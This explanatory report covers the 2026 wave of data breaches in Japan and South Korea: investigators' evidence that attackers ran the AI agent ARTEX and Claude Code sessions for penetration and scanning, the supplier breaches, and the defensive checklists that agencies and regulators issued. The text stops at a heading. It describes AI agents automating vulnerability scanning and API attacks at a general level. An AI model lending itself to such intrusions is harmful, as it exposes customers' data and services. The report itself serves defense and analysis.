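# Corporate defense and cyber insurance after the 2026 AI-linked attacks on Japan and South Korea

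## The attacks of autumn 2026 and the evidence that AI was used

In September and October 2026, hackers attacked companies and public bodies in South Korea and Japan, breaking into banks, brokerages, retailers, restaurant chains and the IT suppliers that serve them. They took tens of millions of personal records and in a few cases shut down services that hundreds of other organizations relied on. Investigators traced some of the attacks to ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI agent for penetration testing (break-in tests that companies commission on their own systems). An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps using software tools.

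Only a small share of the autumn's incidents have published evidence that the attackers used AI tools, but newspapers soon described the whole wave as AI-powered. In this report, an attack is AI-linked if investigators have reported such evidence or have only stated a suspicion, which is a much weaker basis.

The companies that were broken into bear the costs first, though some have insurance. A client pays a premium for a policy, and the insurer agrees to pay for losses up to a limit. The client bears the first part of a loss, called the deductible. First-party cover repays the client's own costs, while third-party cover repays what the client owes to others, such as customers whose data leaked. After an attack, the client sends the insurer a claim notification to report a loss that the policy may cover. Any payout comes later, and there may be none, so a jump in notifications does not necessarily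 mean a jump in payments. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass on part of their risk. Their direct premium is the total they collect from their clients before deducting what they pay for reinsurance.

### South Korea's financial firms

The first intrusions came to light at South Korean banks in late September. By October 8, at least nine banks had disclosed an attack or been named as targets in the local press, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Shinhan Bank said the personal information of about 25,000 customers had leaked, and KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119. The Shinhan data included annual income and loan limits as well as names and telephone numbers, according to 뉴스토마토's *금융사 해킹 16곳…'전액 보상' 어디까지* (2026). A fraudster could use those details to pose as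 a lender over the phone.

The Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, called the whole financial sector to an emergency meeting on October 4, as 박 reported in *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집…“유사 사고시 엄정 책임”* (2026). Police opened an investigation in the days that followed. Targets outside finance included two of the country's mega-churches, which were also looking into attacks that may have involved AI tools, according to *South Korea, Japan Buffeted By Hacks As AI Lowers Bar For Cybercriminals* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

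On October 14 the commission reported new totals of 16 financial firms breached and about 100,000 customer records leaked. *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026) named Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Busan and Hana among the banks. The attackers had also reached savings banks, credit finance companies, mutual finance institutions, electronic payment firms and cryptocurrency businesses. The leaked data included names, contact details, email addresses and resident registration numbers, which are national identity numbers that South Koreans keep for life. The authorities had found no leak of account or card numbers, which would allow direct payment fraud. A Fitch analyst quoted by Claims Journal said the breaches had caused no material financial losses by mid-October, but expected compensation costs and regulatory penalties to follow.

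The regulator warned on October 14 that the number of breached firms could rise, because investigators were still using the attackers' internet addresses to look for further victims. By October 29 the count had reached 20 and included insurers and investment firms, as 전 reported in *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다* (2026). The discoveries came in bursts about two weeks apart: banks in late September; savings banks, credit finance companies and cryptocurrency firms in mid-October; and insurers and investment firms toward the end of the month. The attackers may not have moved through the sector in that order, since a search that starts from known addresses can turn up an old intrusion as easily as a new one.

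### The Japanese leaks and outages

Japan's wave had no such clear starting point, and the number of companies announcing data leaks had been climbing since the summer. In early October, specialists from three security companies pooled what they knew and called the situation abnormal, as 井上 reported in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026). By then, recent victims included Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the convenience store chain Lawson. On October 9, Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity work, spoke of a "national cyberspace emergency".

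The leaks were on another scale from South Korea's. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, listed the worst-hit companies, with these five among them:

| Company | Business | Customer records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCENEXT | Software | 22.51 million |
| Skyticket | Travel booking | 14.64 million |
| Burger King | Fast food | 11.18 million |
| Yakiniku King | Grilled-meat restaurants | 10.78 million |
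| Big Echo | Karaoke | 8.72 million |

The leaks in the table total nearly 68 million records, though a person who is a customer of more than one of the companies may be counted more than once. The smallest of these leaks is about 87 times the total that South Korea's regulator reported for all 16 financial firms. Bank records are usually worth more to a thief than a restaurant chain's, so the numbers overstate the difference in harm, but they matter to a company that has to contact every affected customer.

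The attacks continued through late October. On October 20 GMO Internet Group, a large Japanese internet company, confirmed unauthorized access to a cloud service for investors. Customer information leaked and some customers lost assets, according to News On Japan's *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack*. The intruders may have been able to reach as many as 27,000 servers, and the company asked clients to reset their passwords after reports of unauthorized activity on trading accounts, according to 24matins' *GMO Internet appelle ses clients à la prudence après une intrusion* (2026). Unlike most of the others, this breach involved the loss of money as well as data. On October 28 the government said that intruders had breached an official website for electricity and gas trading information, as Anderson, O'Neill and Gale reported in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen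 Defenses* (2026).

### Three break-ins at suppliers

Some of the most disruptive Japanese incidents began at a supplier. In a vendor breach, attackers break into a company that provides IT services, which exposes or disrupts its clients even if their own defenses are sound. Sim and Teo described three such cases, each involving a different form of harm.

Attackers compromised Scala Communications, an IT vendor that held customer records for other companies. Records leaked from across its client list, including 220,000 from Daiwa Securities and 100,000 from Citizen Watch. These two clients alone account for more than three times as many records as the South Korean regulator's October 14 total.

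At IDC Frontier, a SoftBank subsidiary that runs cloud and data center services, the attackers used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's systems or data until the victim pays a ransom. The company said on October 7 that the attack on its cloud had disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients. The websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters went down. One client, the frozen-food distributor Nissui, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. The attack therefore also disrupted supplies to businesses that may never have heard of IDC Frontier.

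The third supplier, Arcadia, provides emergency alert systems. An intrusion there affected nearly 800 entities, at least 111 of them municipalities that depend on the company to warn residents of disasters. Japan has frequent earthquakes and typhoons, so the possible harm goes beyond privacy. Internal Affairs Minister Hisayuki Fujii responded on October 16 by telling local governments to secure several means of sending disaster information so they would not depend on one provider.

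Insurers have reason to worry about cases like these because one event can cause losses for many of their clients at once, a problem they call accumulation. Insurance works best when clients suffer losses at different times and for unrelated reasons. If a single insurer had covered a large share of IDC Frontier's 495 clients, many of them could have filed claims for the same week.

### Why the incident counts differ

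Sim and Teo reported that Japan had more than 600 corporate incidents by early October, already above the total for all of 2025. TrendAI, the AI security unit of the Japanese company Trend Micro, counted 86 in September, according to Claims Journal.

The two figures differ mostly because the larger one runs from the start of the year and the smaller one covers a single month. TrendAI said that September was up about 18% on August and 37% on July, which implies roughly 73 incidents in August, 63 in July and a little over 220 for the quarter. If the first six months ran at about the July level, the nine-month total would be around 600. The two figures are therefore compatible and could even come from the same tally, though Sim and Teo did not say who compiled theirs. TrendAI's own nine-month total exceeded its figure for all of 2025.

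Read this way, the data show a steep rise but not a sudden break. September was the worst of the three months, though the two before it were already busy.

The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The break-ins at IDC Frontier and Arcadia affected nearly 1,300 clients between them, so counting each client separately would have added more than twice as many incidents as the 600 in the tally. Counting each break-in as one event gives it the same weight as a leak at a single shop. For an insurer, the number of affected clients is often more useful, because each client may hold its own policy.

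The South Korean regulator's figure of 16 is the number of financial firms affected by one series of intrusions. The government's national figure, 1,236 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, covers every industry and was up 20% on a year earlier. It also includes attacks that leak no data, such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Reports of denial-of-service attacks rose 56.7% and reports of ransomware rose 76.8%, while cases of server hacking, probably the category closest to the autumn attacks, fell. The overall growth came before the bank intrusions, which began in late September, and before anyone had linked ARTEX to a bank.

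### What CrowdStrike found in South Korea

The strongest evidence of AI use is in CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, dated October 7, 2026. CrowdStrike, a US security company, identified the servers an attacker used in a targeted campaign to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. The attacker operated mainly from a server in Hong Kong. Another server hosted ARTEX, which CrowdStrike judged the attacker had probably used against the South Korean targets. The company also obtained records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, a coding tool made by the US developer Anthropic.

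ARTEX is open-source software that a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub in 2026. It has no language model of its own. AsiaOne reported that it connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, which do the reasoning, and that its GitHub page has a warning against running it on real online systems. In this campaign, the attacker relied mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, through Claude Code sessions, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), a Yonhap story in The Korea Times.

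The attacker worked through Claude Code, but this does not mean that Anthropic's own model did most of the hacking. The attacker did ask Claude some questions, including where stolen South Korean data is traded, which is part of the reason for thinking that the motive was money.

CrowdStrike's evidence of AI use is about as direct as an outside investigator can hope for. It had the tool on a server and logs of the attacker at work, so it did not have to guess from the speed of the attacks. It was more cautious about the attacker's identity, concluding with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker with a financial motive, based on the tool's origin and prompts written in Chinese. Stanciuc reported in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect* (2026) that CrowdStrike also pointed to a possible individual but could not confirm the link.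 The full extent of the intrusions and the amount of stolen data also remained unconfirmed.

It is less clear how many of the South Korean breaches this attacker carried out. CrowdStrike referred to multiple institutions, and the compromised systems included one at each of two banks. A week later, the Financial Services Commission was still investigating whether the incidents at the 16 firms were connected, whether one attacker was behind them and whether AI was used, according to 도. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) covered the same announcement, describing the attacks as "AI-driven" in the headline but "suspected" in the text. The text is correct, because AI use is established for part of the South Korean campaign and suspected for the rest.

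### What GMO's security arm found in Japan

The main Japanese evidence comes from GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ), a sister company of the GMO business breached on October 20. On October 14 it wrote that the forensic logs of attacks on Japanese companies pointed strongly to AI. Five days later it published firmer findings in a blog post, *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* ("AI Confirmed as the Source of Many Recent Intrusions," 2026).

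The firm's investigators had found ARTEX on a server used to attack Japanese companies. The server had about 20 targets, almost all Japanese, and nine were in the same line of business. This finding led the investigators to six more servers that used AI and also targeted Japanese companies almost exclusively. Each had its own main targets, such as insurance and finance for one, digital gifts and retail for another, and online shops, media and logistics for a third. The firm interpreted this as a series of campaigns, each run from its own server and aimed at a few industries in one country. It inferred that the attackers were using the same method as in South Korea.

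Eight of the Japanese companies that investigators confirmed as targets of the AI-using servers had already announced data leaks in September or October. The link between the servers and the leaks rests on this overlap in targets and timing. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ concluded that a single group had caused multiple breaches, and it passed its information to law enforcement.

The inference is reasonable but not proven for each company. The firm published nothing that traces data stolen from any of the eight through one of these servers, and it did not say which server had targeted which victim. It named ARTEX only on the first server and described the other six simply as using AI, so its findings don't establish that ARTEX breached all eight Japanese companies. It also did not name the eight, so outsiders can't check whether SOURCENEXT or Burger King, for example, is among them.

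The firm was open about its limits. It said that it could speak only for what it had been able to observe, and that it was still looking into whether the attackers had gone after other countries. Eight companies is also a small number beside TrendAI's 86 incidents for September alone. The true number of AI-linked breaches could be much higher, given that the investigators saw only seven servers, but the title of the post runs ahead of what they had shown. (Both CrowdStrike and GMO's security arm sell protection against attacks like these. This is no reason to doubt the server evidence, though it is a reason to read the broader claims with some care.)

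Nobody had confirmed a link between the GMO Internet breach and ARTEX by October 28, 24matins reported. A link was easy to suspect because the breach came to light the day after the blog post, at a company in the same group, during a wave of attacks widely discussed in terms of ARTEX.

### How much of the wave AI explains

There is no published evidence on whether AI was used in most of the other Japanese incidents, including the breaches at three vendors, Scala Communications, IDC Frontier and Arcadia. Sim and Teo describe the wave as a whole as AI-powered, but they reported no evidence of AI use at any of the three. The IDC Frontier attack was ransomware, which criminals used successfully for years before AI agents existed.

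Tom Kellermann, TrendAI's vice-president for AI security and threat research, attributed many of the attacks to Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin, both known for ransomware. He said these groups may in some instances be working with North Korean hackers, as Anderson and colleagues reported. The suspect in the South Korean bank attacks was probably a lone Chinese speaker. At least two different sets of attackers were therefore active in the same weeks, so totals that combine their attacks do not describe a single campaign.

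Kellermann's attribution does not rule out AI, however, because it concerns who attacked, and a ransomware group can use a language model as readily as anyone else. Many specialists think the attackers did use one. One expert told ITmedia NEWS (*止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」*, 2026) that nobody can establish from outside whether AI played a part in a particular incident, but that given the character of the attacks it would be stranger to assume it had not. The specialists from three security firms whom 井上 covered also found AI misuse hard to deny.

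Japan used to be protected by its language, which foreign criminals had trouble with, and by the skilled labor needed to find weak systems. The case for AI as a cause of the surge rests largely on the weakening of these protections. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security company S&J, argued that AI has largely removed the language barrier, and compared the result to "carpet bombing". Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University thought that the recent incidents appeared to involve AI that systematically scans for vulnerabilities and exploits them. Companies can run the same kind of search on themselves through attack surface management, the continuous scanning of their internet-facing systems for weaknesses visible to an outsider.

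These mechanisms are plausible and fit the rise in incidents, but they are inferred from the overall pattern, which has other possible explanations. A few active ransomware groups could produce the same pattern, as could companies looking harder for intrusions and announcing them more readily after their competitors have done so. Claims Journal reported that in mid-October the authorities in both countries were still investigating whether and how AI was involved in many of the breaches.

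Part of the disagreement is about what "AI was used" means. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that one can now assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity. If so, a finding that an attacker used AI is not very informative, since it could mean only that the attacker asked a chatbot to tidy up an email. It is more useful to know whether the attack would have happened without AI. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, said that the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks had modest skills and would probably not have managed them without AI. Nobody has published a comparable judgment, with the evidence behind it, for the large Japanese leaks or for the vendor breaches.

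## How Japanese companies and agencies tightened their defenses

Nine Japanese agencies and institutes issued warnings to businesses between October 7 and 13, while new leaks were still coming to light. The government's hub page on the attacks, *サイバー対応特設サイト* (2026), lists them. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which regulates privacy, issued the first warning on October 7. The police and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, followed on October 8. The National Cybersecurity Office (part of the Cabinet Secretariat), the Financial Services Agency, the communications and economy ministries, and IPA, a state agency that promotes information technology, issued theirs on October 9. NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, followed on October 13.

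The National Cybersecurity Office wrote that security was "no longer only the IT department's problem", as INTERNET Watch reported in *国家サイバー統括室、「もはや情報システム部門だけの問題ではありません」と不正アクセス事案を踏まえ注意喚起* (2026). The Financial Services Agency called for stronger security and also gave advice on handling applications for transactions, presumably because a thief can use leaked personal details to apply in someone else's name. The economy ministry issued a warning and asked companies to share information.

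The agencies needed that information. JPCERT/CC, in *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026), said its knowledge was limited and fragmentary because it was receiving too little technical detail. IPA, in *不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえ、速やかに実施すべき対策等について* (2026), could not tie the attacks to a flaw in any particular product. Because the agencies could not simply tell companies to fix one flaw, they issued long checklists, and companies had to choose the order in which to work through them.

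### Finding the systems that face the internet

IPA wanted companies to start by listing every application they had built or ran themselves that outsiders could reach, and then every external service they used, such as cloud storage or remote-access software. The list had to include services that a single department had signed up for. These are easy to miss because the IT staff may not know they exist, in which case no one patches or monitors them.

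JPCERT/CC added systems meant only for staff to the list, because attackers had taken data from those too. They included employee management systems and business intelligence tools, which companies use to analyze their own data. Their operators had not expected the public to reach them, so a company that checked only its website and customer app could have missed the system that leaked.

Companies that offer a customer app also need to check the servers behind it. NICT's *相次ぐ情報漏洩、その原因の一つは「アプリ解析からのサーバ攻撃」* (2026) describes attackers who analyze a company's public Android app to learn how it communicates with the company's servers, and then attack those servers. It calls this an app-to-backend attack and identifies it as one cause of the leaks. The app itself may have no flaw, because the weakness is on the server, which might, for example, not properly check whether users have the right to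 see the data they request.

A company can't stop people from analyzing an app that it hands out to the public, so NICT told operators to assume that attackers will do it. It asked them to do three things:

- list their servers and public APIs (the interfaces through which apps and servers exchange data) and look for signs of theft;
- check them for flaws and wrong settings;
- in the meantime, switch off APIs they did not need, restrict access to the rest and replace login credentials where necessary.

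Any such list starts to go out of date when someone launches a new campaign site or signs up for another cloud service. Attack surface management, which some insurers offer to clients, helps keep the list current. It may still miss a staff tool or an API that reveals little to outsiders unless they study the app.

### Patching systems or taking them offline

The National Cybersecurity Office asked companies to install security updates quickly, stop using unsupported products, and shut down or delete unused systems and functions. ScanNetSecurity gave the full list in *内閣官房国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえた対応について発表* (2026). The office also recommended regular vulnerability tests. JPCERT/CC added that companies should take administrative functions off the internet unless the business needs them there.

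Disconnecting a system protects it better than patching does. A patch fixes only the flaws that the software's maker knows about, whereas an outsider cannot reach a disconnected system through any flaw. Old campaign sites and abandoned test servers are good candidates for removal, but disconnecting a system that brings in revenue is very expensive.

NTT Solmare, which runs the e-book store Comic C'moA, concluded on October 15 that someone had probably gained unauthorized access to its servers. It stopped the service to look for the cause. The company had not said whether any personal data had leaked, according to セカヤサAIブログ's *NTTソルマーレ／コミックシーモア事案の概要と評価* (2026). The shutdown meant temporarily giving up the store's sales, but waiting for proof might have left an intruder in the servers.

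About a week later, governments and companies rushed to patch their systems after vulnerabilities were disclosed in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Anderson and colleagues reported that Mizuho Financial Group, one of Japan's largest banking groups, rolled out emergency measures.

A flaw in a programming language is harder to deal with than a flaw in one product, because a company first has to find out which of its sites use the language. Some may belong to contractors or to a marketing department that commissioned them years ago. A company that had compiled IPA's list on October 9 would have been about two weeks ahead.

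### Restricting access and holding less data

IPA judged from the published cases that many intrusions began with a compromised account or public-facing service. To protect accounts, the National Cybersecurity Office asked for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It also wanted companies to ban easily guessed passwords, keep administrators to a minimum, and promptly disable the accounts of people who had left or changed jobs.

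These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little to protect a server that answers requests without checking who is entitled to the data, the weakness NICT had described. JPCERT/CC therefore asked companies to control access at every API, including those they had never made public, and to give each user and program only the permissions it needs. It also suggested blocking traffic from regions where a service has no customers. This costs little and keeps out some attackers, though others can get around it by renting a server in Japan.

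The National Cybersecurity Office, IPA and JPCERT/CC all told companies to delete personal data they no longer needed. IPA reasoned that thieves increasingly sell stolen data or threaten to publish it. Unlike most of the recommended measures, deletion works even if every other defense fails. A retailer that has erased former customers' records cannot leak them, and has fewer people to notify after a break-in.

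Companies cannot delete all their data, because the law requires them to keep some records for fixed periods and they need the data of their current customers. The National Cybersecurity Office recommended encrypting what remains. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or in a copied backup file, but it helps much less when an attacker gets in through an application that decrypts the data for its users.

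### Searching the logs for earlier break-ins

Installing a patch does not remove an intruder who has already got in. IPA therefore asked companies to search the logs of each application and external service for anomalies, going back one month at first and then three. These anomalies include an unusual number of errors or failed logins, logins at odd hours or from unfamiliar addresses, accounts that nobody remembers creating, and disabled accounts that have become active again. IPA told companies that found any of these to declare a security incident at once, and strongly recommended hiring a specialist to investigate further.

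A log search going back three months from October 9 would have reached early July, about a month before the earliest activity that JPCERT/CC dated in its advisory. In early August, attackers began to exploit a flaw in Metabase, a business intelligence tool. A company that keeps its logs for only 30 days would have missed this. External services complicate the search because they keep logs for different lengths of time, and the client may see less than the provider does. IPA told companies to work out in advance who could look at which logs.

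JPCERT/CC also published internet addresses that attackers had used, so that companies could look for them in their logs. Such lists are a good place to start, but they catch only part of an attacker's traffic. 西川 (2026), an analyst at the Japanese security vendor Cyber Security Cloud, took addresses published by another firm and compared them with the company's own observations in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*. What looked like a single attacker had used 326 addresses in about 40 minutes to make more than 1,200 requests. The attacker appeared to judge each response before choosing the next move, which 西川 compared to the behavior of an AI agent. (This is a suspicion based on behavior.)

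The figures average roughly four requests per address. A company that searched its logs for one known address would have found only a handful of harmless-looking requests, and an automatic limit on requests from any one address might not have triggered. JPCERT/CC's advice to set separate limits on sensitive functions such as login and password reset would work better, provided the company counts attempts across all addresses.

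### Suppliers that a client does not control

The National Cybersecurity Office warned that attackers get in through contractors with relatively weak defenses, which fits the vendor breaches of the autumn. Before and after signing a contract, the office said, clients should check the contractor's security policy, certificates and audit results, and find out which subcontractors it uses. The contract should state how the contractor handles data and manages access, and require it to report breaches. Clients should share as little personal data as possible and make sure the contractor deletes it when the work ends.

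A company cannot secure a supplier it does not control. It can read an audit report, but it can't install updates on the supplier's servers, and a small client of a large cloud company has little bargaining power. All 495 clients of IDC Frontier could have had excellent contracts and still lost service on the same day. Requiring suppliers to report breaches helps clients by giving them earlier notice, but only after a break-in.

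I think this objection is right about preventing a break-in, and less convincing about the size of the loss.

The client decides how many customer records to give a vendor and how long the vendor may keep them. If Scala Communications' clients had sent fewer records, or insisted that it delete old ones, the attackers would have found less to take.

Outside pressure on suppliers was still weak in October. IPA is preparing a scheme to rate suppliers' security against common criteria, so that clients would not each have to write their own questionnaire, but it won't start until March 2027. A rating describes a supplier's precautions and can't guarantee that they will work.

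A cybersecurity law that took effect on October 1 requires operators of core infrastructure to register important computers and report intrusions. The law firm Miyake warned companies in *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026) not to assume they must register merely because they do business with such an operator. Many suppliers therefore have no direct duty under the law, although their clients can impose similar duties by contract.

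The National Cybersecurity Office issued further guidance in the first week of November, calling for stricter control of contractors and the connections they use. 若杉 (2026), a software engineer, welcomed its clear explanations in *国家サイバー統括室「個人情報の漏えい等につながる不正アクセスへの対策」* but found two gaps. The guidance had no instructions for contractors that run a service on a client's behalf, even though a recent problem had involved an email delivery service. It also did not cover the possibility of an attacker taking over the computer of a company's own administrator.

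### Planning for an outage

Outages got much less attention than leaks. The National Cybersecurity Office asked companies to include cyberattacks in their business continuity plans, protect their backups and agree with contractors on how to work together after an incident. JPCERT/CC asked them to review how they detect and first respond to intrusions. Its advisory specifically covered large data leaks, which it distinguished from the constant ransomware attacks.

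That choice made sense given how many records had leaked, but it left companies with little guidance for cases like IDC Frontier's. Deleting old customer data does not help a food distributor whose ordering system has gone down with its cloud provider. The distributor needs another way to take orders and ship goods, and a backup stored outside that provider. A second provider costs money every month, even when nothing goes wrong, so a company has to decide which few services justify the expense.

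### From Takaichi's order to new measures

The government had a plan for AI and cybersecurity before the autumn attacks. The health ministry (厚生労働省) presentation *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* outlines a package that covered government bodies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure, starting with finance. Several of the largest leaks came from restaurant chains, karaoke bars and travel sites, which were outside the package's main audience.

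Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, called a meeting of ministries and agencies on October 8, the day before most of the advisories appeared. The political response grew after the break-in at GMO Internet Group. On October 24 the company asked the government to help neutralize the source of the attack. Its chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, wrote that GMO had received a ransom demand for $50 million in cryptocurrency and had not paid, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Takaichi Orders Cybersecurity Measures as Attacks Grow* (2026).

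Two days later Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi held the first meeting of a new ministerial group on cybersecurity and told its members to compile an emergency package by the end of the following week. She said the government would use a full range of countermeasures, including "steps to access and neutralize the threat". The new legal framework allows such active cyber defense, in which the authorities act against an attacker's systems. Takaichi gave no details. She also asked Furukawa to work with allies to identify where the attacks came from. Neutralizing a server may stop an attack in progress, but an attacker can rent another one, so companies still have to protect their own systems.

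For companies, the more immediate instructions concerned advice and support. Takaichi wanted information tailored to executives, specialists and the public, and better help from IPA and the police, so that victims would get support wherever they asked first. She also told ministers to consider having IPA's experts run simulated attacks to find weaknesses, and to consider expanding a support service for small firms. 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー被害の相談先と注意喚起を1ページに 個人・事業者の別を明示* (2026) followed what came of these instructions:

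| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 27 | The economy ministry's special help desks for small firms |
| October 29 | A warning from the Consumer Affairs Agency to people whose data may have leaked |
| October 30 | The government's hub page, with six help desks and eleven warnings |

Furukawa said the hub page was a direct response to Prime Minister Takaichi's order. By November 2, the order had produced mostly information and advice. The simulated attacks, the larger support service and the funding for both were still under consideration, and the package was due that week. A separate plan by the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, for a team of "white hat" hackers to find and fix weaknesses dated from the week before Takaichi's order.

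### Whether patching can keep up

Nobuo Miwa of the security company S&J doubted that familiar defenses would be enough. He told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal republished, that attackers had crossed a threshold in "effort, motivation and technical capability" and that their breakthrough had made many old assumptions obsolete. He thought defenses needed a breakthrough too. One assumption at risk is that a company has some time to install a patch after a flaw becomes public. If AI can search the whole internet for that flaw within hours, monthly updates are too slow.

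On October 15, JPCERT/CC confirmed in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026) that attackers had used AI to scan for known vulnerabilities and to attack servers through their APIs. It had examined servers that may have been involved in the Japanese leaks and found that they had also been used to target services in other countries. These findings support those of GMO's security arm and come from an organization that sells no security products, but they don't establish that AI caused any particular company's leak. On October 26, the National Cybersecurity Office still treated AI use as a possibility and warned that similar attacks might continue, as ScanNetSecurity reported in *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026).

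However, the same finding is a reason to keep patching. The attackers were looking for known vulnerabilities, and installing the relevant updates protects a company from them. The National Cybersecurity Office had found several cases of inadequate basic measures, according to a news headline that 若杉 cited. The attackers may not have needed to be especially fast at those companies.

JPCERT/CC warned about the Metabase flaw on August 14, and attackers used the suspicious addresses on its list from early August to early September. A company that installed the fix on the day of the warning would have avoided roughly the last three weeks of these attacks, but it would already have been exposed for several days. Miwa's concern applies to those first days, which will matter more if attackers keep getting faster.

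The government had accepted much of this argument in May. In *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), the National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies jointly warned operators of critical infrastructure to expect faster and larger attacks. They also told operators to prepare for AI to find more flaws and for developers to fix them more quickly. Defenders would then have more patches to install, so they would need AI as well. Project YATA-Shield added advice to deal with the riskiest flaws first and use several layers of defense.

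October's advisories were more conventional, but some of their advice addresses Miwa's concern quite well because it does not depend on defenders moving faster than attackers. An attacker cannot exploit a server the company has switched off or steal a record it has deleted, however good the attacker's AI is.

### Demand for security services and what small firms could afford

Ziegler (2026) reported in *Nach Angriffswelle in Japan wächst die Nachfrage nach Cyberabwehr* that by October 12 technology companies were receiving more and more requests from firms that wanted better protection. IPA probably added to the demand by telling every company with a suspicious log entry or account to consider a specialist investigation. Unlike a large bank, which can keep such specialists on call, a small shop has to find one while many other companies are looking too.

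Small firms could do much of the checklist themselves. Closing old accounts, deleting data, removing unused systems and turning on multi-factor authentication in existing services take mostly staff time. IPA offers a 25-question self-assessment that takes about five minutes, along with security guidelines for small businesses. The economy ministry's help desks give free advice online and through support centers in every prefecture.

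IPA opened a special help desk for suspected break-ins on October 16, announced in *不正アクセス特別相談窓口の開設について* (2026). Companies of any size can call on weekdays or send an email. The staff assess whether a break-in is likely, suggest emergency steps and provide a list of specialist firms. The desk covers the first response, but the company still has to arrange a full investigation.

若杉 pointed out that careful design, testing and constant monitoring take a great deal of money and labor, and thought that many organizations lacked the resolve and the knowledge to do them. For small firms, the closest substitute is the Cybersecurity Otasuketai ("helper team") service, which Takaichi wanted to expand. Private providers sell it as a low-cost package that combines monitoring, help after an incident and insurance.

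## How South Korean banks and their regulator responded

The attackers got into South Korea's banks through outer systems used by loan agents, staff and contractors, but did not enter the core network that holds accounts and moves money. The Financial Services Commission therefore aimed most of its orders at those outer systems. It issued instructions and warnings in early October, then drafted binding rules in November, by which time the number of breached firms had more than doubled.

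### The way in through loan agents and staff

A loan agent is an outside salesperson who finds borrowers for a bank. At Shinhan, the attackers broke into a mobile service that these agents use to look up customers, according to 뉴스토마토's *AI해킹공격에 속수무책 금융권…보안 전면 재검토해야* (2026). The entry points at three other banks were similar:

| Bank | Way in | People whose data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Mobile lookup service for loan agents | About 25,000 customers |
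| KB Kookmin | Mobile work-support system for staff | 99 customers and 20 employees |
| Hana | Sales-support system | 89 customers |
| Busan | External web server | 11 contract developers |

Banks had given loan agents' systems a lower priority than internet banking and the core network. South Korean banks also separate their internal systems from the internet, which makes the core network hard to reach from outside. But loan agents can't use their service unless it is reachable from outside. One bank official told 뉴스토마토 that such systems can be relatively weak, and that monitoring and upgrades cannot fully stop hacking methods that keep changing.

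The systems held a lot of customer information, although no money moved through them. The leaked data included addresses, employers, incomes and loan limits. The incomes and loan limits could help a fraudster pose as a lender.

Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025, but the attackers bypassed most of the defenses this paid for. According to Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026), they repeatedly probed the weaker entry points and probably used credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen usernames and passwords on other services. AI may have helped the attackers choose where to try this old technique, but at most of the breached firms that was only a suspicion.

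### The order of October 4

The authorities had anticipated this kind of attack. On September 9, the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, called in the firms' security chiefs to discuss hacking with AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (Financial News, 2026). Attackers first reached KB Kookmin 18 days later.

At the emergency meeting on October 4, the commission told firms to block all outside access that their business did not require, 박 reported. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, pointed to neglected areas such as external web servers. He also told firms to look for places where a user could bypass the login checks.

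The access ban did little to protect systems like the one the attackers used, because a bank could reasonably argue that its loan agents needed their lookup service. The instruction about login checks mattered more for those systems.

Lee also warned that the commission would hold a firm strictly responsible under the law if it neglected the necessary checks after attack details and past cases had been shared, and then suffered a similar incident. Because the warning applies to neglect, a firm that acted on the shared information and was breached anyway would have a defense, at least on the wording that 뉴스토마토 quoted.

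Two days later, 최 (2026) suggested in *'자율시정·점검'만 강조한 금융당국…금융권 해킹 책임론 번지나* that the authorities would face blame too. They had relied on spoken warnings and voluntary correction without building a proper legal basis. The October 4 order was open to the same criticism, because it gave firms instructions but created no new rule.

### The twelve-point check

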